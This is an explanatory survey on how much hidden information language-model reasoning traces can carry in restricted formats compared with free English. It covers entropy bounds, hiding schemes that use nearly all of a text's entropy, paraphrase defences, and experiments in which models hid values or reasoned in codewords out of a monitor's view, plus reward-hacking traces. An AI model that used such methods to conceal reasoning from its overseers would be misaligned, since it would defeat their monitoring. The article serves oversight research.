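# How Much Hidden Information Restricted Reasoning Formats Can Carry Compared with Free-Form Text

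## Reasoning traces, hidden information and restricted formats

A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Most traces are in ordinary English and are usually called chain of thought. AI developers and outside evaluators read these traces, or have a second model read them, to learn what a model is trying to do. This practice relies on the assumption that the wording of a trace carries no information beyond what a reader can find in it. But English has several ways to say almost anything, and a model could in principle choose among them to encode information that no reader notices. Hiding a message in innocuous material is called steganography.

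One possible remedy is to limit a model's choice of wording by having it reason in a restricted format, where a grammar, type system or proof checker accepts only traces that follow its rules. It is hard to say whether this leaves less room for hidden information than English does, and how much less, because formal languages also allow the same thing to be written in different ways.

### Why overseers read traces

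*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a reasoning trace to be informative to an overseer. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and models tend to write it out even when they don't need to. The first reason follows from the architecture of transformers, which nearly all leading models use. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, in which information moves only upwards. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory.

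Reading reasoning traces has already proved useful, because models that exploit a flaw in their training rewards have often written explicitly about doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". When a monitor flags such a line, the developer can block the action, replace it or look more closely.

The working-memory argument shows that some of the relevant information is in the trace, but not that people can read it. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on models' tendency, learned from human text, to use words as humans do. They think this tendency could weaken if developers scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that scores only the final answer, or if they reward traces for looking a certain way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites evaluations by Guan and colleagues in which most current frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. It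 also finds that correct answers often come with invalid traces, more so on harder problems.

### Free wording and training pressure

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022) is an early account of how hidden content could get into a trace without any intention to deceive. The argument depends on optimization pressure and on what Ray calls the null space of natural language, meaning the many ways a text can vary without changing its apparent content. For example, "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" tell a listener roughly the same thing, and punctuation, word order and spelling can vary too. Optimization pressure matters because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

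In Ray's hypothetical case, a model works through a problem in several steps and has access to a useful clue only at the first. Its trainers sample many traces, keep the successful ones and train the model on them, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's probabilities. At first the model chooses between equivalent phrasings at random, but some of these choices happen to correlate with the clue. Traces with this correlation succeed slightly more often, so they enter the training set more often, and the correlation grows. The penalty favors correlations in places where a change of wording departs little from the original model's probabilities. Eventually the phrasing of the early steps passes the clue to the later ones, and a human reader notices nothing odd.

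One commenter on the post objected that the penalty compares probabilities token by token, so it penalizes a model that always picks "My stomach is grumbling" where the original model was undecided, whether or not a human cares about the difference. Ray agreed but replied that hiding information incurs the smallest penalty where the original model was already undecided. The commenter still expected useful information to go into the content of the reasoning rather than its grammar, because language models vary less in their grammar than in their ideas. Another commenter asked why a model would hide a helpful fact instead of writing it openly.

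That last objection is strong when training doesn't penalize a model for reasoning openly. But *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) points out that training may reward the right answer while penalizing some of the steps that lead to it, because they make the text too long or because the user would not expect them. The replies to Ray's post also contain both remedies discussed in the later debate, which are paraphrasing the trace and constraining the output so that the model has fewer free choices.

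### Three kinds of hidden or illegible reasoning

A trace can be unreadable without being disguised, and a disguised message need not involve any reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, therefore separate three behaviours:

- In steganographic messaging, a model hides a value it already has inside innocuous text. Example: the prompt contains a number, and the model's choice of opening sentence in an answer about cooking records it.
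- In encoded reasoning, a model computes step by step in an illegible format and makes no attempt at disguise. Example: it keeps a running total in nonsense words.
- In steganographic reasoning, a model computes step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. Example: it writes out a geometry solution whose phrasing stores the running total of an unrelated sum, and reads each stored value back to get the next.

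Only steganographic reasoning would let a model reason at length without alerting a monitor. A model that only sends hidden messages can include only information it was given or can work out without writing out its steps. Encoded reasoning looks strange, so a monitor could flag it.

Papers differ in their terms: Roger and Greenblatt, following Lanham and colleagues, write "encoded reasoning" for what Schulz and colleagues call steganographic reasoning. In a small demonstration, Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, on political questions where agreeing with the user meant first working out the user's politics. The model had to infer these from the user's birth year and opinion of the president elected when the user was a given age. Each of 18 possible election years had its own bland opening sentence, and the model learned to write the sentence that matched the year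 and then choose its answer accordingly. It agreed with the user about 80 percent of the time, against 54 percent for a model that answered directly. The gain disappeared when the opening sentences were chosen at random, so it depended on the year encoded in the sentence. The model stored only one value, using an encoding the researchers taught by example, and in two of six training runs it did not learn to use that value accurately.

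According to Schulz and colleagues, no one had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model as of September 2026. They suggest three possible explanations: current training may do little to reward hiding reasoning in traces, models may lack control over their traces, or the skill may be hard to learn. Their experiments support the last explanation for most tasks.

### From a JSON schema to a checked proof

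People designed most restricted formats to make reasoning correct rather than to prevent hidden messages. The formats differ in how much a checker can reject.

A JSON schema is the least restrictive of the restricted formats. JSON is a plain-text notation for records made of named fields, and a schema lists which fields a record must have and what type of value each takes. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) have a 7-billion-parameter model write each step as a record containing an identifier, the earlier steps it depends on, the rule it applies and the conclusion. A schema alone would accept any text in the conclusion field, but Chen and colleagues require a formal proposition there and pass it to a prover.

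A small grammar can restrict what each step contains. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) requires every step to open with the name of a rule and every calculation to appear as an equation, as in "Compute-Add: 6+7=13". Typing also adds a check on what goes into each rule. Compute-Add takes two numbers and returns a number, and a check on units rejects the sum of a dollar amount and a count. Some steps can fail these checks, because the basic criterion accepts a trace when half of its steps pass typing, 60 percent meet the preconditions of their rule, and a typed path connects the premises to the answer.

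A machine-checked proof is the most restrictive of these formats. In Lean 4, a widely used proof language, a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the object has the right type, and one wrong step makes the whole proof fail. Small models struggle to write Lean. When Chen and colleagues asked two 7-billion-parameter models to write Lean code after each step in English, only a small fraction of the scripts compiled, so they used records instead.

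A short inference shows the range. It comes from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), where it serves as a sample for models that translate English into Lean. In English it might run:

> The cat is blue. Anyone who is blue is nice. So the cat is nice.

As a JSON record, with `h1` and `h2` standing for the two premises:

```
{"id": "s1", "dependencies": ["h1", "h2"],
 "rule": "modus ponens", "conclusion": "Nice(cat)"}
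```

As a Lean proof:

```
axiom Thing : Type
axiom cat : Thing
axiom Blue : Thing → Prop
axiom Nice : Thing → Prop
axiom h1 : Blue cat
axiom h2 : ∀ x : Thing, Blue x → Nice x
theorem goal : Nice cat := h2 cat h1
```

The last line applies the general rule `h2` to the cat and to the fact `h1`. This is Lean's version of modus ponens, which derives q from "if p then q" and p.

The English version could start from the conclusion, join the sentences with "since", or call the cat "it". The record has no place for "since", but its identifier could be `s1` or `a`, and its two dependencies could come in either order. In the Lean version, the writer can choose every name, swap the lines for `h1` and `h2`, and break the last line in two with an intermediate result. Lean's checker accepts all of these variants, so a format can strictly limit which steps are valid and still leave choices in how to write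 them. The checker treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, and the textbook on Lean's website, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, says that proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". That holds for the checker, but someone who reads the source text still sees which names the writer chose, and a code could use those choices to carry information.

### Token masking

A prover inspects a finished step or a finished proof and rejects it if it fails. Grammar-constrained decoding works earlier and keeps illegal text from appearing at all. At each step a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, from which the software draws the next token. A grammar engine follows the text so far with a parser, which keeps track of such things as an open bracket or an unfinished field. Tokens are often several characters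 long, so the engine has to test the whole byte sequence of each candidate against the grammar, as *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) sets out. The engine then sets the score of every illegal token to minus infinity, in the description that *XGrammar-2* (2026) gives, and this makes the token's probability zero. Finally the software divides the surviving probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to one, a step that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out:

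P′(v) = P(v) / Z for each permitted token v, and 0 for every other token,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to the word "so", 0.3 to a comma and 0.2 to a closing bracket, and the grammar permits only the comma and the bracket. The comma then has probability 0.6 and the bracket 0.4.

The mask removes options and keeps the model's relative preferences among the rest. Many options can remain. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small model write code that had to name a memory buffer. A grammar that allowed any identifier permitted 32,451 tokens as the first piece of the name. Their method, which updates the grammar as the program grows, permitted only buffers the program had already declared.

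### Bits and entropy

Comparing a choice among 32,451 names with a choice among three, or an even choice with a near-certain one, takes a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record which option someone drew from a distribution. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

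H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a long record of its tosses is mostly heads and can be written in a shorter form. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. With n options, entropy is at most log₂ n, and it equals log₂ n only when all n are equally likely.

The buffer name can be any of 32,451 permitted tokens, so the ceiling on the entropy of that choice is about 15 bits. Zhang and colleagues add up these ceilings over a completed text and call the total free_bits, which is zero for text that the grammar fixes completely. The actual entropy may be far below the ceiling, because a model may put nearly all its probability on one name. A mask can even raise the entropy of a single choice. If a model gives 0.98 to "so" and 0.01 each to a comma and a bracket, the entropy is about 0.16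 bits. If the grammar forbids "so", the other two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

### Four views

Some argue that restricting the format leaves less room for hidden information because it removes most of the ways of saying the same thing. Others argue that much of that room remains under a grammar, since the model can still choose names, order and the route to the result. Advocates of a canonical form, a single representative for all traces that count as equivalent, hold that rewriting each formal trace into that form removes these remaining choices. Defenders of English reply that a paraphraser, a separate and trusted model that rewrites a trace and keeps its meaning, does as well without any formal language. They can cite Roger and Greenblatt, who found that paraphrasing limited the hiding schemes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

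## How hidden capacity is defined and measured

Hidden capacity is the number of bits a trace can carry, beyond its plain meaning, to a reader who knows the code. Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is one measurement of it. Other ways to measure it are to count the traces a format allows, compute the entropy of the traces a model would ordinarily write, plant a message and see how much of it survives a rewrite, or check whether a trace helps one reader more than another. These methods can give very different numbers for the same text, so a comparison between English and a restricted format has to use the same method for both.

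### Counting the allowed traces

If a format allows N different traces, a trace can carry at most log₂ N bits, because N traces can represent at most N different messages. This bound holds for any code and any model, provided the reader receives only the trace. If the length can vary, N is the total number of traces across all lengths. This raises the bound by at most log₂ of the number of possible lengths, or 10 bits for a trace of up to 1,024 symbols.

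The count usually grows exponentially with length, so a growth rate in bits per symbol is a convenient measure for long traces. For example, a rule might allow only strings of the letters a and b in which no two b's are adjacent. It allows 2 strings of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four. From length three on, every allowed string is either an allowed string one letter shorter followed by a, or an allowed string two letters shorter followed by ab, so each count is the sum of the previous two. At length 10 the rule allows 144 of the 1,024 possible strings, which is 7.2 bits instead of 10. The ratio between successive counts approaches 1.618, so long strings can carry about log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit without the rule.

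Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication gives a general method for any format that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The method uses a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the number of symbols that take the automaton from state i to state j. With each added symbol, the number of allowed strings eventually multiplies by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, so the growth rate is log₂ of that eigenvalue. The rule about b's needs two states, with the automaton in state 2 if the last letter was b and in state 1 otherwise. Its matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), its eigenvalues solve x² = x + 1, and the larger solution is about 1.618. The method is exact if every allowed string follows only one path through the automaton.

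A finite automaton cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth, which JSON and most programming languages require. A context-free grammar can. Its growth rate comes from a generating function, a power series in which the coefficient of xⁿ is the number of allowed strings of length n. The rules of the grammar translate directly into an equation for this function. For example, a balanced string of brackets is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a balanced string, a closing bracket and another balanced string. This gives

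B(x) = 1 + x²B(x)², so B(x) = (1 − √(1 − 4x²)) / 2x².

If such a series has a finite sum up to x = ρ and diverges beyond it, the growth rate is log₂(1/ρ). This again requires each string to have only one derivation in the grammar. The square root above has no real value beyond x = 1/2, so balanced brackets have a growth rate of 1 bit per symbol, the same as brackets in any order. A grammar can reject almost all strings and still keep most of the capacity. At length 20, only 16,796 of about a million bracket strings are balanced. At length 100, fewer than one in 500 is balanced, but the balanced strings can carry about 91 of the possible 100 bits.

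The counting bound needs no assumption about how a model behaves, but it is often far too high, as with the 15-bit ceiling on the buffer name in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The count also includes a trace's open content, since proofs of different results are different traces. Counting only the ways to write a single derivation avoids this, but leaves out whatever the model could encode in its choice of derivation. Rates per symbol can also mislead when two formats need different lengths. A format with a capacity of 0.694 bits per symbol that needs 1.5 times as many symbols has slightly more total capacity than one with 1 bit per symbol.

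### The entropy of ordinary traces

To reach the counting bound, a model would have to write every allowed trace equally often, which would look odd to anyone who knew how it normally writes. An overseer can compare the statistics of the traces with the cover distribution, which gives the probability of each trace when nothing is hidden. If hidden messages must leave the statistics unchanged, they can carry no more bits than the entropy of the cover distribution.

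Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made this kind of security precise. An observer sees a text and has to decide whether it is innocent or contains a hidden message. Cachin measures how hard this is by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, between the two distributions:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)).

P_C(x) is the probability of text x in the cover distribution, and P_S(x) is its probability when texts carry hidden messages. A scheme is ε-secure if the divergence between P_C and P_S is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, which means the distributions are identical and no statistical test can tell them apart.

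Suppose a model opens a step with "so" 90 percent of the time and with "hence" the rest. Two allowed words give a counting bound of 1 bit, but the entropy is only 0.47 bits. A code that used the full bit would need each word half the time. The divergence between the model's usual word choices and the code's would then be 0.53 bits, the difference between the counting bound and the entropy. An observer who sees a single step, and thinks a hidden message is as likely as not, could guess correctly whether one is present 70 percent of the time. Over 100 independent steps, the divergence adds up to 53 bits and detection is nearly certain, because about 50 steps would open with "so" where the observer expects 90.

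How much a model can hide depends on what the overseer checks. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) defines capacity relative to a detector, which is any function that labels each text as suspicious or not. The texts the detector passes form its permissible set. The secure capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit while the chance of a decoding error and the chance of detection both fall to zero as the text grows longer. The paper assumes the sender knows how the detector works, which is the worst case for the overseer.

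If nothing alters the text in transit, secure capacity equals the growth rate of the permissible set, which is the set of texts the detector accepts. For a program that checks only grammar, that set is all grammatical texts, so the counting bound is the capacity against an overseer who checks only grammar. Harmsen and Pearlman show that under Cachin's perfect security, the limit is the entropy of the cover distribution.

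They also prove that shrinking the permissible set never increases capacity, and that two detectors applied in turn leave no more capacity than the stricter one alone. But the reduction may be negligible. One of their example detectors flags any binary string in which more than half the digits are ones. It rejects about half of all strings, but halving the number of strings removes only one bit per string, however long the string is, so the capacity remains 1 bit per symbol.

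Nobody can list every English trace with its probability, so researchers have to estimate entropy from samples. Roger and Greenblatt sample one answer per question, compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position, and add these up. This is easy for anyone with access to the probabilities. However, it measures the entropy of what the model currently writes, which equals the cover entropy only if that text carries no hidden information.

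### What survives a rewrite

A paraphraser changes the trace before anyone reads it, and so does a program that puts formal traces into canonical form. What matters then is how much of a hidden message is left afterwards. To test this, Roger and Greenblatt give a hiding program a question and a random string of n bits, M. The program, which can call on language models, writes an answer with M hidden in it. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder that knows the hiding scheme reads the result and produces a guess, M̂. The information that survives is the mutual information

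I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂),

the uncertainty about M before seeing the guess minus the uncertainty that remains after it. The test also tracks the quality of the answers. A hiding scheme that made answers much worse would not last through training, and a paraphraser that did so would be of little use.

Computing this quantity directly would take the probability of every guess for every message, and a string of 30 bits has more than a billion possible values. Roger and Greenblatt had about 250 questions in each of two datasets. They therefore recorded only f, the share of messages that the decoder recovered without a single error, and assumed that in all other cases every wrong guess was equally likely. Under that assumption the surviving information is

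C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The first term is the number of bits sent, and the other two are the uncertainty about the guess when the message is known. With n = 30 and f = 0.1, the formula gives 30 − 0.33 − 27.14, or about 2.5 bits. This is 0.47 bits less than a tenth of the 30 bits sent, because the reader cannot tell which guesses are correct.

The formula underestimates the information carried because it counts only messages recovered in full. If a decoder always gets exactly one of the 30 bits wrong, at a random position, it never recovers a whole message, so f is zero and C is practically zero. The reader still has 25 bits of information, since the only uncertainty is which position is wrong. For random messages, Fano's inequality guarantees that the true figure is never below C, apart from sampling error in f. If 10 percent of 256 messages arrive intact, the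 standard error of f is about 2 percentage points, enough to shift the estimate between roughly 2 and 3 bits.

Roger and Greenblatt tried two other formulas. One treats the message as n separate bits and measures how often each flips. This works badly when messages arrive either whole or not at all. In the example with f = 0.1, it would give 0.2 bits instead of 2.5. The other formula counts how many messages come back with no flipped bits, one flipped bit, two and so on. It gave the highest figures, but mostly because it fit noise, and it gave 0.1 bits for purely random guesses. They say their results hardly depend on the choice of formula, but note that the bit-by-bit version greatly underestimates the capacity of some schemes.

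A larger uncertainty comes from the choice of hiding scheme. In Harmsen and Pearlman's theory, capacity in the presence of a rewriter is the highest mutual information that any scheme can achieve without being detected, so testing one scheme gives a lower bound on capacity. Roger and Greenblatt interpret their results as an upper bound on what models can do, assuming that their programs hide messages at least as well as a model could. This assumption is plausible because the programs can run many steps in series, and because the encoder and decoder agree on the scheme in advance, which a model may be unable to arrange. But Roger and Greenblatt concede that an advanced model, after long reinforcement learning, might exploit irregularities of language that people would not think of. They also left out schemes that exploit quirks of their paraphraser, reasoning that a developer could train the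 paraphraser against such schemes.

### Comparing two readers

The surviving-information test uses planted messages, but an overseer examining a deployed model's traces has no known M to compare them with. The obvious alternative is to check the traces against a cover distribution. However, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that no trusted cover distribution exists for a reasoning model. In the classical setting, something outside the sender's control determines what innocent messages look like, whereas reasoning traces come from the model under suspicion. Collecting a sample of innocent traces would require already knowing which traces are innocent, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Another model's traces are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies a great deal between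 models and training methods.

Entropy computed from the suspect model's own probabilities is an unreliable ceiling because it can be lower than the amount of information the model is hiding. Roger and Greenblatt's model, for example, recorded an election year in its opening sentence. If it had learned the code perfectly, it would always write the same sentence for a given user, and the entropy of that choice, given the prompt, would be zero. A reader could still learn from the sentence which of 18 years was meant, which is up to 4.2 bits of information. A model that chose among the 18 sentences at random would have an entropy of 4.2 bits, the correct ceiling. Entropy can also be much higher than the amount the model could hide, since it includes open choices such as which method to try first.

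Anwar and colleagues avoid the cover distribution by looking at what readers can do with a trace. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. When the suspicion is that a model hides reasoning from its overseers, the model that wrote the trace is also the Receiver. Both readers attempt an auditing task with known answers, first without the trace and then with it. The usable information for each reader is its improvement in score, in principle with the best strategy open to it. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

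Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is the share of the trace's usefulness that only the Receiver can use. If a trace raises the Receiver's accuracy from 40 to 90 percent and the Sentinel's from 40 to 60 percent, the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 30/50 = 0.6.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, write traces for school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a puzzle about tracking coin flips. They enciphered each word with probability p by replacing every letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. This cipher leaves digits unchanged, so they first spelled out the mathematical expressions in words. The Sentinel read the enciphered version and the Receiver read the original. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose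 smoothly from 0 for plain text to 1 for fully enciphered text. This confirms that the measure responds to degrees of concealment, but the concealment was artificial, and the Receiver never had to decode anything.

Two further tests used models that did write in code. In one, reinforcement learning taught models to replace "heads" and "tails" with codewords in the coin puzzle. For a model with four codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of them and 0.29 when it knew two. In the other test, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to reason in cipher about a program with a backdoor, and asked readers to recover the secret input that triggers it. The gap grew as training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 read the traces better than Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they had more in common with the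 model that wrote the traces.

The gap thus depends on the choice of Sentinel, and a poor choice can create a false alarm. In a test with loan applications, a model wrote summaries that encoded the applicant's nationality in the capitalisation of headings, and the lender's decision depended on nationality. The Receiver predicted every decision correctly, while the Sentinel predicted only 48 percent, compared with 68 percent on ordinary summaries. Much of the shortfall came from the summaries' unfamiliar style rather than the code, since the Sentinel's accuracy rose to 65 percent when it first rewrote them in its own style. An audit can also miss hidden information if the Receiver deliberately does badly or the auditors fail to elicit its best performance.

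The gap depends just as much on the choice of task, so a trace can hide information even when the gap is zero. When Anwar and colleagues left the digits readable in enciphered traces, the gap was close to zero for predicting the answer but large for finding sentences in which the model remarked that it was being tested. They also prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some hidden message is irrelevant to all of them and so produces no gap. A message can also go undetected if it is useful only in combination with a fact that the audit leaves out, such as whether the model is in real use.

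The size of the gap also does not measure how many bits are hidden. One bit can produce a large gap if it decides the answer, while a long message that is useless for the task produces none. The measure is best suited to finding harmful uses that an auditor can name in advance. The counting bound and the surviving information are more direct ways to compare the capacity of two formats.

| Measure | What is needed to compute it | Upper bound, lower bound or estimate |
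|---|---|---|
| Log₂ of the number of allowed traces | The grammar and a limit on length | Upper bound for any model, if the reader receives only the trace |
| Entropy of the cover distribution | The probabilities of traces with nothing hidden in them | Upper bound if hidden messages must leave the statistics unchanged; only an estimate if the probabilities come from the suspect model |
| Surviving information, by Roger and Greenblatt's formula | A hiding scheme, a defence, a decoder and a few hundred test messages | Lower bound for the scheme tested, apart from sampling error; upper bound for a model only if the model cannot hide messages better than the scheme |
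| Steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues | Traces that can be shown to both readers, a task with known answers and a trusted Sentinel | Estimate of usefulness, in units of task performance instead of bits |

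## The case that restricted formats leave less room

The argument for restricted formats has four steps:

1. A model that must pass every statistical test can hide at most as many bits as the entropy of the cover distribution.
2. The entropy of a whole trace is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it.
3. At many positions a grammar permits only one token, and a choice with one option has zero entropy.
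4. A trace in a restricted format therefore has less entropy than the same reasoning in English, and less room for hidden information.

The limit and the sum are theorems, and anyone can inspect a grammar for forced tokens. But the conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption, that the tokens the grammar leaves free gain less entropy than the forced tokens lose.

### Why entropy is a ceiling

Suppose a sender hides a random message of n bits in a trace, and a reader who has the sender's key always recovers it. With the key fixed, different messages must produce different traces, so the trace has to vary at least as much as the message does. Under perfect security, traces with hidden messages follow exactly the cover distribution and so have exactly its entropy. With M for the message, K for the key, X for the trace that carries the message and C for an ordinary trace, this gives

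n = H(M) ≤ H(X | K) ≤ H(X) = H(C).

Most modern schemes aim for weaker security, in which no efficient test can distinguish traces with hidden messages from ordinary ones. The entropy ceiling still holds if the overseer can compute the cover probabilities P(x). A sender who exceeded it would have to write traces that are, on average, less probable than ordinary ones, and an overseer could detect this by averaging −log₂ P(x) over many traces.

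The second step is the chain rule for entropy:

H(X₁, …, X_T) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(X_T | X₁, …, X_{T−1}).

The average number of bits needed to record a whole trace equals the sum of the average bits needed to record each token, given all the tokens before it. This holds even when the tokens depend on one another. A closing bracket that the grammar forces adds zero bits to the sum.

A token that is almost forced adds very little. If a model writes one token with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, the entropy is

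0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits.

When a model normally picks one of two tokens 99% of the time, the rarer token carries 6.64 bits, but a sender who wants to escape notice can use it in only about one of every hundred choices. Hiding a single bit therefore takes at least 12 or 13 choices on average, and a thousand choices can hide about 81 bits. If both tokens were equally likely, a thousand choices could hide 1,000 bits.

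### How close existing schemes come

A ceiling is a useful estimate of capacity only if some known scheme comes close to it. Two schemes from April 2026 use nearly all of the available entropy, while some earlier schemes with a security proof used far less. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports that one of these earlier schemes, Discop, used only 39 percent in its basic form when tested on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

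Yan and Murawaki's scheme treats the message as one large number, and each token narrows the range that number could be in. A token with probability 1/4 leaves a quarter of the range and so conveys 2 bits, while a nearly certain token leaves almost the entire range and conveys almost nothing. Fractions of a bit carry over from one token to the next instead of being lost to rounding. Keyed randomness keeps the probability of every token exactly as the model set it.

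The scheme hid 128-bit messages in 1,000 GPT-2 texts at a rate of 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98 percent of the entropy. Three human judges did no better than chance at picking out the texts with hidden messages. Yan and Murawaki prove that the divergence from ordinary text is zero, but they support the near-100 percent figure only by experiment. Two of their results for longer messages are slightly above 100 percent, presumably because the sampled texts happened to be a little less probable than average.

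Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, reach a similar result with a different method. Many earlier schemes tried to read some bits from each token immediately and wasted entropy when several messages fit the same token. In this scheme, the reader keeps a list of the messages that are still possible and removes those that don't fit each new token. A short check string at the end identifies the right message. On three models of about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3), the scheme used between 98 and just over 99 percent of the entropy. Pang and Bai also prove a lower bound on its capacity that comes close to the entropy.

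Entropy is therefore both an upper limit and a realistic estimate of how much a well-equipped sender can hide. But in both experiments, the sender was a program that read the model's probabilities and replaced the random draw of each token with its own choice. A model hiding information from its overseers would have to do the equivalent within its own computation.

### Nearly deterministic text

Low entropy makes hiding messages slower but doesn't rule it out. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves that a sender can hide messages in any form of communication with enough min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely option. The theorem requires every block of communication to have a min-entropy above 1 bit, so even the most likely option for a block must have a probability below 1/2. It also assumes that pseudorandom functions exist.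 These are keyed functions whose outputs look random to any efficient test that lacks the key.

The sender only needs a way to draw samples from the cover distribution, not a description of it. It draws blocks until the keyed function maps one to the next bit of the message, then sends that block. To anyone without the key, the blocks look like ordinary samples.

The token with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has a min-entropy of 0.014 bits, far below the 1 bit the theorem requires. But Hopper and colleagues let a block be as long as the sender likes, even several emails long. If each token is an independent choice with these probabilities, the most likely block of 69 tokens has probability 0.99⁶⁹, just under one half, so the block has just over 1 bit of min-entropy and the theorem applies. A grammar could prevent this method only by leaving so little choice that a whole trace, or everything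 a model writes over many traces, stays below 1 bit of min-entropy.

The guaranteed rate is very low, however. Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees*, analysed a version in which the sender draws at most twice for each bit. If the blocks have min-entropy δ, a bit can arrive wrong with a probability of up to 1/4 + 2^(−δ)/4. Correcting the errors leaves a rate of

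R = 1 − H(1/4 + 2^(−δ)/4) bits per block,

where H(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. The rate falls to zero as the text becomes deterministic. At δ = 1 it is 0.046 bits, so the formula guarantees only one hidden bit for every 22 blocks, or about 1,500 tokens. The entropy ceiling for the same text is one bit for every 12 or 13 tokens.

A sender can hide more bits per document by drawing more samples, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) studies senders that know only the min-entropy of the cover distribution and can only sample from it, where each sample is called a document. Any secure and reliable scheme of this type that hides w bits per document needs at least c·2^w samples for each document sent, where c approaches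 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as security and reliability approach 1. Hiding 10 bits in one document therefore takes at least about 190 samples, and hiding 20 bits takes at least about 190,000. The paper also gives a scheme that nearly matches this bound, using 2^w samples. It fails with probability 2^(w−h) at min-entropy h, so w has to stay well below h.

In nearly deterministic text, this forces the sender to use very long documents. If each token has two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, a passage needs 690 tokens to reach a min-entropy of 10 bits. A sender that draws the whole passage at once can hide 5 bits in it with 32 draws, and fails one time in 32. The passage has about 56 bits of entropy, but hiding even 40 bits this way would take at least 200 billion draws.

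Dedić and colleagues note that senders who know more about the distribution can be much more efficient, so the need for repeated draws should not be counted as a safeguard. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token as it writes, and the range-coding program used only these probabilities to hide nearly as much information as the entropy allows, without repeated draws. The entropy is therefore the limit to rely on for a reasoning model.

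### A limit that doesn't depend on detection

The entropy ceiling applies only if the model has to keep its usual token frequencies. If it writes the token with probability 0.99 and the token with probability 0.01 equally often, each choice carries a full bit, about 12 times the ceiling. An overseer who knows the usual frequencies would soon notice, but Anwar and colleagues argue that a reasoning model has no trusted cover distribution to compare against.

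A trace can't carry more information than the counting bound, log₂ of the number of traces the format allows, even if the model doesn't try to avoid detection. A strict format can keep the number of allowed traces small. Suppose a format numbers the steps automatically and fixes the order of the fields. Each step names one of 16 rules and two of ten premises, listed in numerical order, and these choices determine the conclusion. There are then 16 × 45 = 720 possible steps, so each step carries at most 9.5 bits and a 20-step trace carries at most 190. Many of these bits are open content, since any reader can see which rule and premises the model chose.

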